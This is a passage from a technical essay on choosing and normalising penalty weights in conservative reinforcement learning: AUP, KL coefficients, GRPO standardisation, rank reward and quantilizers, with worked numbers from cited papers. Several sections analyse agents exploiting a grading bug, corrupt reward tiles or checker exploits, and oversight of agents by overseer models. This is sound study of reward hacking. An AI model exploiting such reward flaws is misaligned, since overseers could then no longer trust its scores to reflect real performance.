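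Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version of AUP that averages the changes in value without dividing by SCALE. Its weight λ is again measured in task reward per unit of auxiliary value, so if you doubled all the auxiliary rewards, you would have to halve λ to keep the penalty the same.

### Workable weights follow the scale of the cost

Robotics researchers have long penalised energy use or wear, which are measured in physical units. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward for speed in metres per second and a penalty for power in watts. The penalty weight is therefore in metres per second per watt, and measuring power in kilowatts would multiply it by 1,000.

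At a penalty weight of 0.003, the robot stood still and used 55 watts. At 0.001, it ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second and used 775 watts. Running added 1.25 points of reward and used 720 more watts, so it scores higher than standing still only if the weight is below about 1.25/720, or 0.0017. Neither weight produces a moderate walk, though both seem like reasonable choices.

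Removing the reward for exceeding a target speed helped, but the best weight still depended on the target. For robots following a variable target, the weight that gave the most accurate speed was 0.001 at 0.1 metres per second and 0.0003 at 0.5 metres per second. The units were the same in both cases, so no unit conversion could have made one weight best for both. The reward available from using an extra watt depends on how fast the robot is already moving.

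Bohez and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed weight with a minimum speed. The robot minimises power while meeting that minimum, and the algorithm learns the relative weight of speed and power during training. For fixed targets from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, the robot exceeded the target by at most 0.05 metres per second. At the 0.5 target it used 143 watts, compared with 251 watts for a fixed weight of 0.001. As with a KL budget, the designer sets a limit in one unit without having to convert it into the other.

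Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) tested penalty weights at two cost scales in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. Their agent explores a grid with four holes and maximizes the entropy of its visits, a measure of how widely it explores. Each hole originally had a cost of 50, every other square had a cost of −0.001, and the average cost was meant to stay at or below zero. They tried penalty weights from 0.0005 to 0.01. When they reduced the cost of a hole to 2, they needed larger weights for similar results and tried values from 0.013 to 0.25, about 25 times as high. They conclude that the weight should vary inversely with the scale of the cost.

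Increasing the weight was right, but the penalty is the square of the excess cost. Dividing every cost by 25 therefore divides the penalty by 625, so an exact conversion would multiply the weight by 625. A factor of 25 probably sufficed because the results barely depend on the weight once it is large enough. On the original task, raising the weight from 0.005 to 100 hardly changed the final entropy, though training took about 10,000 epochs instead of 2,200.

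The experiment also changed more than the unit, because the cost of safe squares stayed at −0.001. The original costs allow the agent to spend about 1/50,000 of its time in holes, and the new costs allow 1/2,000. The results support the claim that a workable weight changes with the scale of the cost, but they can't establish the exact rule.

### Adjusting λ to a target violation rate

Because the right λ depends on so many choices, an algorithm could search for it while the agent is running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a generalised form of AUP. A set of overseers, such as smaller language models, scores each available action. The penalty Δ(s, a) is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between an overseer's score for the action and its score for a cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with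 the highest U(s, a) − λ·Δ(s, a), where U is its own utility score.

After each action, the algorithm observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

λ_new = λ_old + η·(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of violations and η is the step size. With α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a method for controlling long-run error rates without assuming anything about which situations the agent will meet.

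Overman and Bayati leave out SCALE because the algorithm tunes λ anyway. If the designer added a duplicate of every overseer, Δ would double and the algorithm would settle on weights half as large. The target α is a pure number and wouldn't change.

The step size, however, now has the unit that λ has. Adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ_0)/(η·T)

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ_T the weight after T steps. The losses and the target are pure numbers, so η must be in units of utility per unit of penalty.

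How far λ can rise depends on the threshold λ̄, which is the largest value of

(U(s, a) − U(s, a₀))/Δ(s, a)

over all states and actions, with a₀ as the baseline action. Once λ reaches λ̄, no gain in utility is worth its penalty, and the agent always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a loss, so λ can't rise much further, and the average loss over T steps is at most

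α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1)/T

Suppose λ̄ = 1, λ_0 = 0 and η = 0.1. After 100 steps, the average loss is at most 11 percentage points above the target. If the designer multiplies the utilities by 10 and leaves η alone, λ̄ rises to 10 and the bound becomes 101 points above the target, which guarantees nothing. The agent would then need about 920 steps to get the original guarantee. Raising η to 1 restores that guarantee at 100 steps, because every λ is then ten times what it was, so the agent makes the same choices and incurs the same losses. If λ_0 isn't zero, the designer has to multiply it by 10 as well.

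Forgetting to rescale η matters less than forgetting to rescale a fixed λ, because the long-run violation rate still approaches the target or falls below it. The mistake affects how long that takes. If η is too large for the utilities, a single violation can push λ past λ̄, after which the agent takes only the baseline action until enough safe steps have passed.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games annotated for ethical violations, using η = 0.1 and a starting weight of λ = 0. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% over 100 steps. The highest λ in each run averaged 0.82, 0.57 and 0.49 for the three targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess at the 5% target to the short run. Utilities and overseer scores both ranged from 0 to 10. If the utilities had ranged from 0 to 100, the same η would have adjusted λ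 ten times too slowly.

Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed λ of 0.2 in a gridworld that the agent has to cross without harming wildlife, which is dense in summer and sparse in winter. In one 70-step summer run, the adaptive agent did less harm than the fixed one (61 compared with 88). In winter it did more harm (55 compared with 19) but visited more cells (36 compared with 19). They consider this the right tradeoff because each step is less dangerous in winter. However, the adaptive agent did slightly more harm across the two runs combined, and they show only one fixed weight.

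The target in this experiment limits how often the agent harms any animals, so stepping on one animal and stepping on eight both count as a loss of 1. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

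## Normalising the reward to make a coefficient a pure number

A designer can also rescale the reward instead of the coefficient. Dividing every score by a number s in the same unit as the scores gives a reward with no unit. AUP's SCALE does this for the auxiliary rewards, and the same step works for the main reward under a KL penalty. The agent then behaves as if it had the original reward and a coefficient of β·s. The designer chooses β, now a pure number, and s comes from the task. If the reward changes to a·r + b, with a > 0, s changes to a·s and the policy stays the same.

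### Which changes each scale absorbs

The usual choice for s is the standard deviation of the scores. Standardising the reward also subtracts the mean, which doesn't affect the policy. For a language model, the designer can compute the standard deviation over the responses to one prompt or to a batch of prompts.

The batch-wide standard deviation includes the differences in average score between prompts, so it depends on where each prompt's zero is set, which has no effect under a plain KL penalty. Suppose two prompts each have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding 10 to every score on the second prompt raises the batch-wide standard deviation from 1 to 5.1, and the penalty becomes about five times as strong on both prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

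Another choice for s is the distance between two percentiles of the scores, such as the 5th and the 95th. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses percentile scaling with one fixed entropy coefficient in very different domains. A few extreme scores can inflate a standard deviation but hardly change these percentiles. However, if more than 95% of the scores are equal, the distance is zero and the designer can't divide by it. Any increasing transformation of the scores transforms each percentile in the same way, but not the distance between them, so this scale compensates only for affine changes.

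Rank reward replaces each response's reward with the share of base-distribution responses that it outscores, usually counting a tie as half a win. In the four-action example, A, B, C and D have ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The table gives the probability that the agent picks D under three versions of the scores.

| Reward in the objective | Scores 0, 1, 2, 3 | Scores 0, 10, 20, 30 | Scores 0, 1, 4, 9 |
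|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, β = 1 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Standardised, β = 1 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.705 |
| Rank, β = 0.25 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

Standardising the reward removes the effect of the tenfold increase but not of the squaring, and ranking removes both effects. The results for a fixed β with many prompts are as follows.

| Reward in the objective | New unit for all prompts | New zero for each prompt | New unit for each prompt | Strictly increasing change |
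|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | policy can change | same policy | policy can change | policy can change |
| Divided by batch-wide deviation | same policy | policy can change | policy can change | policy can change |
| Divided by each prompt's deviation or percentile range | same policy | same policy | same policy | policy can change |
| Rank within each prompt | same policy | same policy | same policy | same policy |

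### Standardising equalises only the leading term

After standardisation, σ equals 1, so the approximation KL ≈ σ²/(2β²) becomes KL ≈ 1/(2β²). A coefficient of 1 then gives a divergence of about half a nat and a reward gain of about one standard deviation.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, uses this kind of reward. The model answers each prompt several times, and a checker usually marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model's pass rate on a prompt is p, the marks have variance p(1 − p), so with raw marks the leading term of the divergence is p(1 − p)/(2β²). That is about 13 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.02. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, show that standardising replaces it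 with 1/(2β²) whatever the pass rate. (They use the reverse divergence, KL(γ‖π), which has the same leading term.)

The rest of the divergence still depends on p. A right answer's standardised reward exceeds a wrong answer's by g = 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 but 7.1 at p = 0.02. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(g/β). With β = 5, a pass rate of 0.5 rises to 0.60, and a pass rate of 0.02 rises to 0.078. The table gives the exact divergences in nats, with rewards standardised using the mean and standard deviation under the base distribution.

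| Pass rate p | Raw, β = 5 | Standardised, β = 5 | Standardised, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00045 | 0.051 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 0.00034 | 0.0084 | 0.020 |
| Leading term | p(1 − p)/50 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

The next term in the expansion is the skewness of the scores divided by 3β³. For right-or-wrong marks the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is large and positive on hard prompts and large and negative on easy ones. The agent moves furthest on prompts it answers correctly about half the time when the marks are raw, and on the hardest prompts when they are standardised. At β = 1 the divergence is 11 times as large on the hard prompt as on the even one, so a fixed coefficient on a standardised reward can still give very different divergences.

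### The dispute over dividing by the group's standard deviation

Researchers disagree about whether GRPO should divide by the group's standard deviation, mainly because the division changes how much the model learns from each prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it causes a "question-level difficulty bias" by giving questions different weights in the objective. Normalising over a whole batch, which is more common in reinforcement learning, would avoid this. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also notes that very easy and very hard prompts can have small standard deviations, and that dividing by them can make the gradients unstable.

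Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is a prompt's pass rate, instead of the average of p. A small improvement in p therefore counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much as it would without the division. In Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the objective's gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's aims. In Bay and Yearick's controlled run, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

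In small groups the weights can't vary much. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33, if one or seven are right, and 0.5 if four are right. Dividing by it therefore multiplies the marks by between 2 and 3.02 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports average multipliers of 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%. The prompts differed more in how often they contributed at all, since a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. The hardest prompts contributed at an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

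Some experimental evidence supports the critics. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores by 0.06 on average. But this result is for one model on one kind of task, in which the model learns to express its uncertainty.

Dr. GRPO keeps the unit of the reward, so when answers are marked 0 or 1, the KL coefficient β is in correct answers per nat. All such tasks share this unit, so normalisation is less necessary than with a reward model whose scale is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues set β to zero in their GRPO baseline, so the choice of unit doesn't matter there.

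Small groups also change the balance between reward and penalty. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a prompt with a pass rate of 5%, groups of eight produce on average only 54% of the gradient that very large groups would. Their analysis omits the KL term, which small groups don't shrink in the same way. If the penalty still applies to groups that contribute no reward gradient, it is about 1.9 times as strong relative to the reward as the large-group formula implies. The difference is small for a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, where groups of eight produce 93% of the gradient.

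### Whitening during training makes the coefficient drift

The formulas for standardised reward assume the scale comes from the base distribution, but training software often recomputes it from the latest batch, a step called whitening. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the scale is then the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards. The effective coefficient, in the original unit of reward, is β times that standard deviation, and it changes as the policy does.

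In the four-action example, with β = 1 and the standard deviation taken under the base, the effective coefficient is 1.12 and the agent picks D 61% of the time. If whitening uses the current policy instead, the spread of scores shrinks as the agent comes to favour D. This lowers the effective coefficient, so the agent favours D even more. The process can stop only at a policy that is optimal for the coefficient given by β times its own standard deviation. With β = 1 no such policy exists, and the agent ends up always picking D. With β = 2 the effective coefficient settles at about 2.03, compared with 2.24 under the base. For these scores, the threshold between the two outcomes is a β of about 1.16.

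The drift can also strengthen the penalty. With the grading bug that awards 100 points to one response in a million, the standard deviation under the base is 0.1. Once the policy produces the buggy response 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 10, and the penalty is 100 times as strong as at the start. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation doesn't change under the optimal policy, so there is no drift.

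GRPO samples its groups from the current policy, so its coefficient also drifts as the policy changes. For a prompt with a base pass rate of one half and β = 1, the optimal pass rate is 0.88 if the standard deviation is fixed at its base value. Adding the KL penalty to Bay and Yearick's large-group objective gives 2·arcsin(√p) − β·KL, which increases with the pass rate p until p reaches 1. With groups of eight, the pass rate stops rising at about 0.91, since the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group is 0.33.

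The effect of normalising also depends on where the penalty is applied. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, note that PPO-style methods subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it as a separate loss. If the software subtracts the penalty before standardising, it divides the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so their balance doesn't change and β keeps the unit of the original reward. Two training programs can therefore both use "normalised rewards" and β = 0.05 but weight the penalty quite differently. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of rewards during training, which would let readers recover the effective coefficient.

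### Rank reward gives the coefficient ordinal invariance

Rank reward removes the scale most completely. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call it calibrated reward, compute it separately for each prompt and prove that it is invariant to every strictly increasing transformation of the reward. The invariance holds because rank reward depends only on the order of the scores, which such a transformation preserves. The optimiser receives the same numbers, so the policy is the same for any fixed β. This holds even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. A KL coefficient on rank reward therefore has the same invariance as a quantile size q.

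If the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, β also fixes the divergence. For any u between 0 and 1, choose t so that a base response scores at most t with probability u. Apart from events of probability zero, the response's rank is at most u exactly when its score is at most t, so its rank is at most u with probability u. The ranks of base responses are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the base model and the reward.

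The optimal policy reweights this uniform distribution by exp(u/β). The ranks of its responses have density exp(u/β)/Z, where

Z = β·(exp(1/β) − 1)

and integrating gives

mean rank = 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β

KL = (mean rank)/β − log Z

Neither formula depends on the reward or the base model. Balashankar and colleagues prove this independence for a wider family of transformed ranks. The table gives some values and the largest factor by which the policy can multiply any response's probability.

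| β | Mean rank | KL (nats) | Largest multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.041 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 1.303 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 3.605 | 100 |

The mean rank is also the share of comparisons with the base policy in which the new policy's output has the higher reward. With β = 0.1, this share is 90%.

For small β, the largest factor by which any probability is multiplied is almost exactly 1/β, which is a quantilizer's cap when q = β. The quantilizer's bound on hidden costs therefore carries over, with about 1/β in place of 1/q. At a cap of 10, the quantilizer reaches a higher mean rank (0.95 compared with 0.90) but diverges by 2.303 nats instead of 1.303. When q = β is small, the two divergences always differ by about one nat.

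Transforming the ranks means choosing the reward's shape again. If the reward is the logarithm of the rank, the optimal policy weights each response by its rank to the power 1/β. This is the distribution of best-of-n sampling with n = 1 + 1/β, so β = 0.1 matches best-of-11 and gives a KL divergence of 1.489 nats, compared with 1.303 for untransformed ranks. For models that will later use best-of-n sampling, Balashankar and colleagues use an exponential such as exp(10u), which ranges from 1 to about 22,000. A coefficient of 0.1 would hardly restrain the policy on that scale. The value of β is still independent of the original reward, but it is comparable between runs only if they use the same transformation.

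### Ties can undo the equal divergence

Right-or-wrong marks have many ties, so their ranks are not uniformly distributed. The ordinal invariance still holds, but the divergence again depends on the pass rate, and also on how the designer counts ties.

If a tie counts as half a win, a right answer has rank 1 − p/2 and a wrong one has rank (1 − p)/2, where p is the pass rate, so the gap is 1/2 at every pass rate. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which gives a right answer rank 1 and a wrong one rank 1 − p, so the gap is p. On a prompt with a pass rate of 2%, β = 0.1 raises the pass rate to 75% under the first rule and to 2.4% under the second. Matrenok and colleagues treat rewards with only a few possible values as a separate case and estimate the normalising constant Z directly, because the formula for it no longer holds.

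The rule for ties also matters for the one-in-a-million grading bug. The buggy response scores 1,000 standard deviations above the base's mean reward, so with a standardised reward, β must be very large to keep the response rare. With rank reward and ties counted as half a win, its advantage is 1/2. At β = 0.1 the agent then produces it about 150 times as often as the base does, or 0.015% of the time. If ties count as full wins, the bug gives almost no advantage. But a rare correct answer among many wrong ones gets the same rank reward as the bug, so counting ties as full wins also suppresses learning on hard prompts.

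### Estimating ranks and testing them

A designer has to estimate ranks by sampling the base model. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses for each prompt. By their error bound, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated ranks on a given prompt are within 0.136 of the true ones. An error of that size changes a response's weight by a factor of about 4 at β = 0.1. Any response that beats all 100 samples gets rank 1, so the estimate can't distinguish between responses in roughly the top 1%. This limits the use of very small coefficients, because at β = 0.01 the optimal policy draws most of its responses from that top 1%.

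The experiments suggest that rank reward performs well despite these errors. Balashankar and colleagues first used a helpfulness reward model to compare the scores and ranks of 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so equal gaps in score didn't mean equal gaps in rank. They then trained models with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.09 and had a separate, larger model compare their responses with the base model's. At a given divergence, rank reward won more of these comparisons than the competing methods did on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as many on summarisation. The results were also similar to GRPO's.

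Matrenok and colleagues use ranks for a different reason, which is to compute the normalising constant Z exactly. Their method needs Z because it trains the model to match the optimal policy's probability for each response. With normally distributed raw rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their 8-billion-parameter model passed 32.7% of tests on a set of programming problems, compared with 30.2% for Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of responses. Performance also improved when they used more base samples to estimate the ranks.

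These comparisons measure performance, so they don't show whether a fixed β produces the same divergence on every task. The closed form predicts that fully trained models will diverge by 3.6 nats at β = 0.01 and 1.4 nats at β = 0.09, whatever the reward model. A designer could test this by swapping the reward model while keeping β fixed, then comparing the realised KL.

### Normalising discards information about stakes

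Normalisation can discard differences in the size of rewards that may matter. Suppose the reward is in dollars, and typical responses differ in value by $10 on one prompt and $1,000 on another. Standardising each prompt separately gives both a KL divergence of about 1/(2β²) nats, although each nat gains 100 times as many dollars on the second. Dividing instead by a batch-wide standard deviation, computed after subtracting each prompt's mean, removes the unit but preserves the 100-fold difference. This is the better choice if the designer trusts comparisons of reward between prompts.

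For many reward models, normalising may lose little information about stakes. A gap between two scores from a Bradley–Terry model measures how consistently labellers prefer one response to the other. Labellers may agree almost unanimously about an obvious spelling mistake but split over a subtle, dangerous error in a drug dose. The raw score gap would then be larger for the spelling mistake, even though the dosing error matters more. If the designer knows that some prompts have higher stakes, setting a separate coefficient for those prompts is safer than relying on the reward model's scale to reflect the difference.

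Ranking the responses to a prompt also discards how much worse one is than another. With β = 0.1 and continuous scores, the agent produces the lowest-ranked responses about 1/2,200 as often as the base does, whether they are slightly rude or catastrophic. A raw reward with an accurate and very large penalty for the catastrophic response would make it much rarer.

### Normalising magnifies noise

When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores may be grading errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies those errors. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the grader makes a fixed error on each response, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the raw reward and β = 1, the agent diverges by about 0.005 nats. After standardisation, it diverges by about 0.5 nats, but true quality rises by only a tenth of its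 standard deviation. If the grader's errors were instead redrawn each time it scored a response, they would average out of the expected score but still inflate the standard deviation, making the agent too cautious.

Some algorithms, such as Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO, discard groups whose answers all have the same mark. Bay and Yearick find that this would apply to 44% of groups on Big-Math when each group has eight answers. Discarding these groups doesn't help when the checker makes a mistake. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets a standardised reward of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get.

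A designer can also set a minimum for s, so that small differences stay small. The minimum has to be in the same unit as the reward, which brings back part of the original problem. If the minimum is 0.05 and someone multiplies all the rewards by 100, the minimum will rarely apply, and the agent will respond to differences it previously ignored.

### Normalising makes the coefficient depend on the base distribution

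With a raw reward, the relative probability of two responses depends only on their own scores, their base probabilities and β. After normalisation, it also depends on every other response the base model might have given.

Suppose a model's scores are continuous, and someone replaces half of its responses with gibberish that scores lower than everything else. The ranks of the remaining sensible responses now run from 0.5 to 1, so the differences between them halve. With β = 0.1, the agent's average response used to beat 90% of the original responses. Counting only sensible responses, it now beats about 81%. Standardising the reward can shrink these differences much more. If the original scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and the gibberish scores −100, the overall standard deviation rises to about 50, so differences between sensible responses shrink by a factor of about 50.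 At β = 1, the agent then mostly learns to avoid gibberish.

Under a raw reward, a designer can remove unwanted responses from the base model without changing how strongly the agent distinguishes between the rest, whereas under a normalised reward the removal also changes the effective coefficient. The designer then has to recompute the scale or the ranks and check β again. Defenders of normalisation can reply that a conservatism parameter is supposed to measure departure from the base distribution, and quantile sizes and KL budgets also mean different things for different base models, but the designer still has this extra work.

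## Which parameters can be fixed across tasks

A designer who finds a good setting on one task will usually want to reuse it on the next. "Fixed across tasks" can mean three things. The agent might keep the same policy when someone rewrites the reward for a single task. It might reach the same outcome, such as the same share of correct answers, from different base distributions. Or it might keep the same balance between a higher score and the risk of hidden harm on tasks that have little else in common.

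The invariance proofs show only that an agent's policy stays the same when the designer changes how they write the reward, with the same actions and base distribution. A new task can change the actions, the base distribution and the mistakes in the reward at the same time.

### The same success rate from different base models

Right-or-wrong marks make the question about outcomes easy to answer exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a checker that gives each output 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Let p be the share of the base model's outputs that are valid. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a valid output by exp(1/β). To raise the valid share to a target v, the designer therefore needs

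1/β = log( v/(1 − v) ) + log( (1 − p)/p )

and the policy then diverges from the base by

KL = v·log(v/p) + (1 − v)·log( (1 − v)/(1 − p) )

A quantilizer makes each valid output 1/q times as likely, as long as q is at least p, so it reaches the target when q = p/v. If it shares the remaining probability among the invalid outputs in proportion to their base probabilities, it gives the same policy as the KL rules, because all of these rules then multiply the probability of every valid output by one factor and that of every invalid output by another.

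The table gives the settings that produce 90% valid outputs from three base models. Dymetman calculates the β values for the raw reward, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Valid under the base | β, raw reward | β, standardised reward | ε (nats) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.228 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 90% | infinite | infinite | 0 | 1 |

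None of these parameters can be fixed across tasks. If a base model already meets the target, the agent should not deviate from it, which requires an infinite penalty coefficient, a KL budget of zero or a quantile size of 1.

Suppose the designer tunes each parameter on the middle model and uses the same value for the other two. The shares of valid outputs are then as follows.

| Setting kept | Base 10% valid | Base 50% valid | Base 90% valid |
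|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.455, raw reward | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| β = 0.91, standardised reward | 81% | 90% | 99.7% |
| ε = 0.37 nats | 43% | 90% | 100% |
| q = 0.56 | 18% | 90% | 100% |

The quantile size has the widest invariance of the four settings but comes furthest from the target on the weak model. It can make an output at most 1.8 times as likely, which raises a 10% probability to 18% at most. The standardised coefficient comes closest because dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between right and wrong answers when right answers are rare.

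Some training methods vary β for similar reasons. For example, *expo* (2026) argues that a single coefficient can't suit both hard and easy batches, and multiplies β by a bounded function of the model's accuracy on the current batch. The bounds keep the coefficient within the same order of magnitude. That range is wide enough to cover the difference between 0.228 and 0.455, but no bounded multiplier can produce the infinite coefficient that the strong model needs.

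*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) holds the divergence near a target of 0.03 instead. Its training procedure multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above the target and divides β by 1.5 when it is more than 20% below. β always stays between 0.02 and 0.15. Because the procedure standardises rewards, these limits don't depend on the unit of reward. But as the table shows, base models that diverge by the same amount can have very different success rates.

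### Specifying the success rate itself

Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate v and deriving β from it. A target of 90% means the same thing for every base model, whereas the rate a fixed β produces depends on how good the model was to begin with. The designer can run the checker on a batch of base outputs to estimate p, then calculate β from the formula.

The estimate doesn't have to be very precise. If the true p is 10% and a sample of 100 outputs gives an estimate of 7% or 13%, the resulting policy's outputs are valid about 93% or 87% of the time, respectively. It is harder to estimate p for very weak models. If only one output in a thousand is valid, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the formula then gives no usable coefficient.

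For a language model, p also varies between prompts. Suppose the base model produces valid outputs 10% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the other half. The average is 50%, so the formula gives β = 0.455. With that β, the trained model's outputs would be valid only 74% of the time on average. Reaching a 90% average requires a β of about 0.28. A designer who wants 90% on every prompt needs a separate estimate of p and a separate β for each prompt.

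The target also has to be higher than the base model's rate. With a base rate of 95% and a target of 90%, the formula gives a negative β, which would train the model to make more mistakes. A sensible procedure would then leave the model unchanged.

When a task gives partial credit, the same approach can target an average score, but that target depends on the unit of reward. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, a target of 2.5 points has to become 250. A target success rate stays the same because it is a probability.

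The formula also assumes that training can reach the optimal policy. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, where each symbol is 0, 1 or 2 and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The base model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't reliably match the last symbol to the first while keeping the middle one varied. It puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

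As β approaches zero, the optimal policy would instead spread its probability over all nine valid sequences, with about half on the six that the trained policy abandons. Dymetman presents this kind of collapse as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a guarantee. Even so, two models can meet the same target while one has lost most of its variety.

Even with perfect training, a target success rate doesn't limit how far the agent moves from the base model. Raising the valid share of outputs from 50% to 90% makes each valid output 1.8 times as likely, but raising it from 0.1% to 90% makes each one 900 times as likely and requires a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. Any exploits that the checker accepts become more common by the same factor. A fixed success rate therefore allows the largest shift when the base model is weakest, so it can't also serve as a fixed level of caution.

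### The best quantile size depends on hidden costs

To compare gain with risk, the designer needs some limit on what the reward leaves out. Carey writes true performance as the score plus an implicit reward that the agent never sees. Suppose the implicit reward is never above zero, so that it is purely a hidden cost, and let k be an upper limit on its expected size under the base distribution. Since a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely,

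true performance ≥ V(q) − k/q

where V(q) is the average score in the top fraction q. Lowering q raises the first term but also raises the possible hidden cost.

Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. Then V(q) = 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = √(2k) if k is at most 1/2. With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for following the base distribution.

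If the designer multiplies the scores by 100 and leaves k at 0.02, the calculated best q becomes √(0.04/100), or 0.02. That is correct if the new task offers 100 times as much for the same hidden cost. If only the unit has changed, k should also be multiplied by 100, to 2, and the best q is still 0.2. Using 0.02 in that case would lower the guarantee on the original scale from 0.8 to −0.01, which is worse than not optimising at all.

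Using a quantile size therefore requires only a ranking, but choosing one requires the score and the hidden cost to be in the same unit. The best choice also depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores are squares of uniformly distributed values and k is still 0.02, the best q is about 0.15.

Small errors in q do fairly little harm. In the uniform example, doubling or halving the best q lowers the guarantee only from 0.8 to 0.75. The best q scales with the square root of the ratio of hidden cost to the range of scores, so a designer could reasonably keep the same q on two tasks if their ratios are within a factor of four of each other.

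The guarantee weakens if the reward can also understate an action's value. Carey shows that if the implicit reward can be as high as c, the quantilizer may lose a further (1 − q)·c/q, because hidden benefits in the base distribution can mask larger hidden costs. With k = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the best q in the uniform example rises from 0.2 to 0.49. If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, either full maximisation or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

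The number of decisions also matters. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 1/2 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. To limit that factor to 10, the agent would need q of about 0.79 at each step.

### The number of good options also matters

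*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar square-root rule for an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward is at least δ. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a small fraction q of states have corrupt rewards. If, for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states meet the threshold, the best guarantee comes from setting δ = 1 − √q, which is 0.8 when one state in 25 is corrupt. Like a satisficer's threshold, δ is in units of reward.

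The accompanying experiment used a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles. The corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. At δ = 0.8, the average true reward was 0.05 with one goal tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. The theory predicts some improvement, because a random choice among the high-reward tiles lands on the corrupt one half the time with one goal tile but only a fifth of the time with four. Only the grid with four goal tiles has enough high-reward tiles to satisfy the assumption at δ = 0.8.

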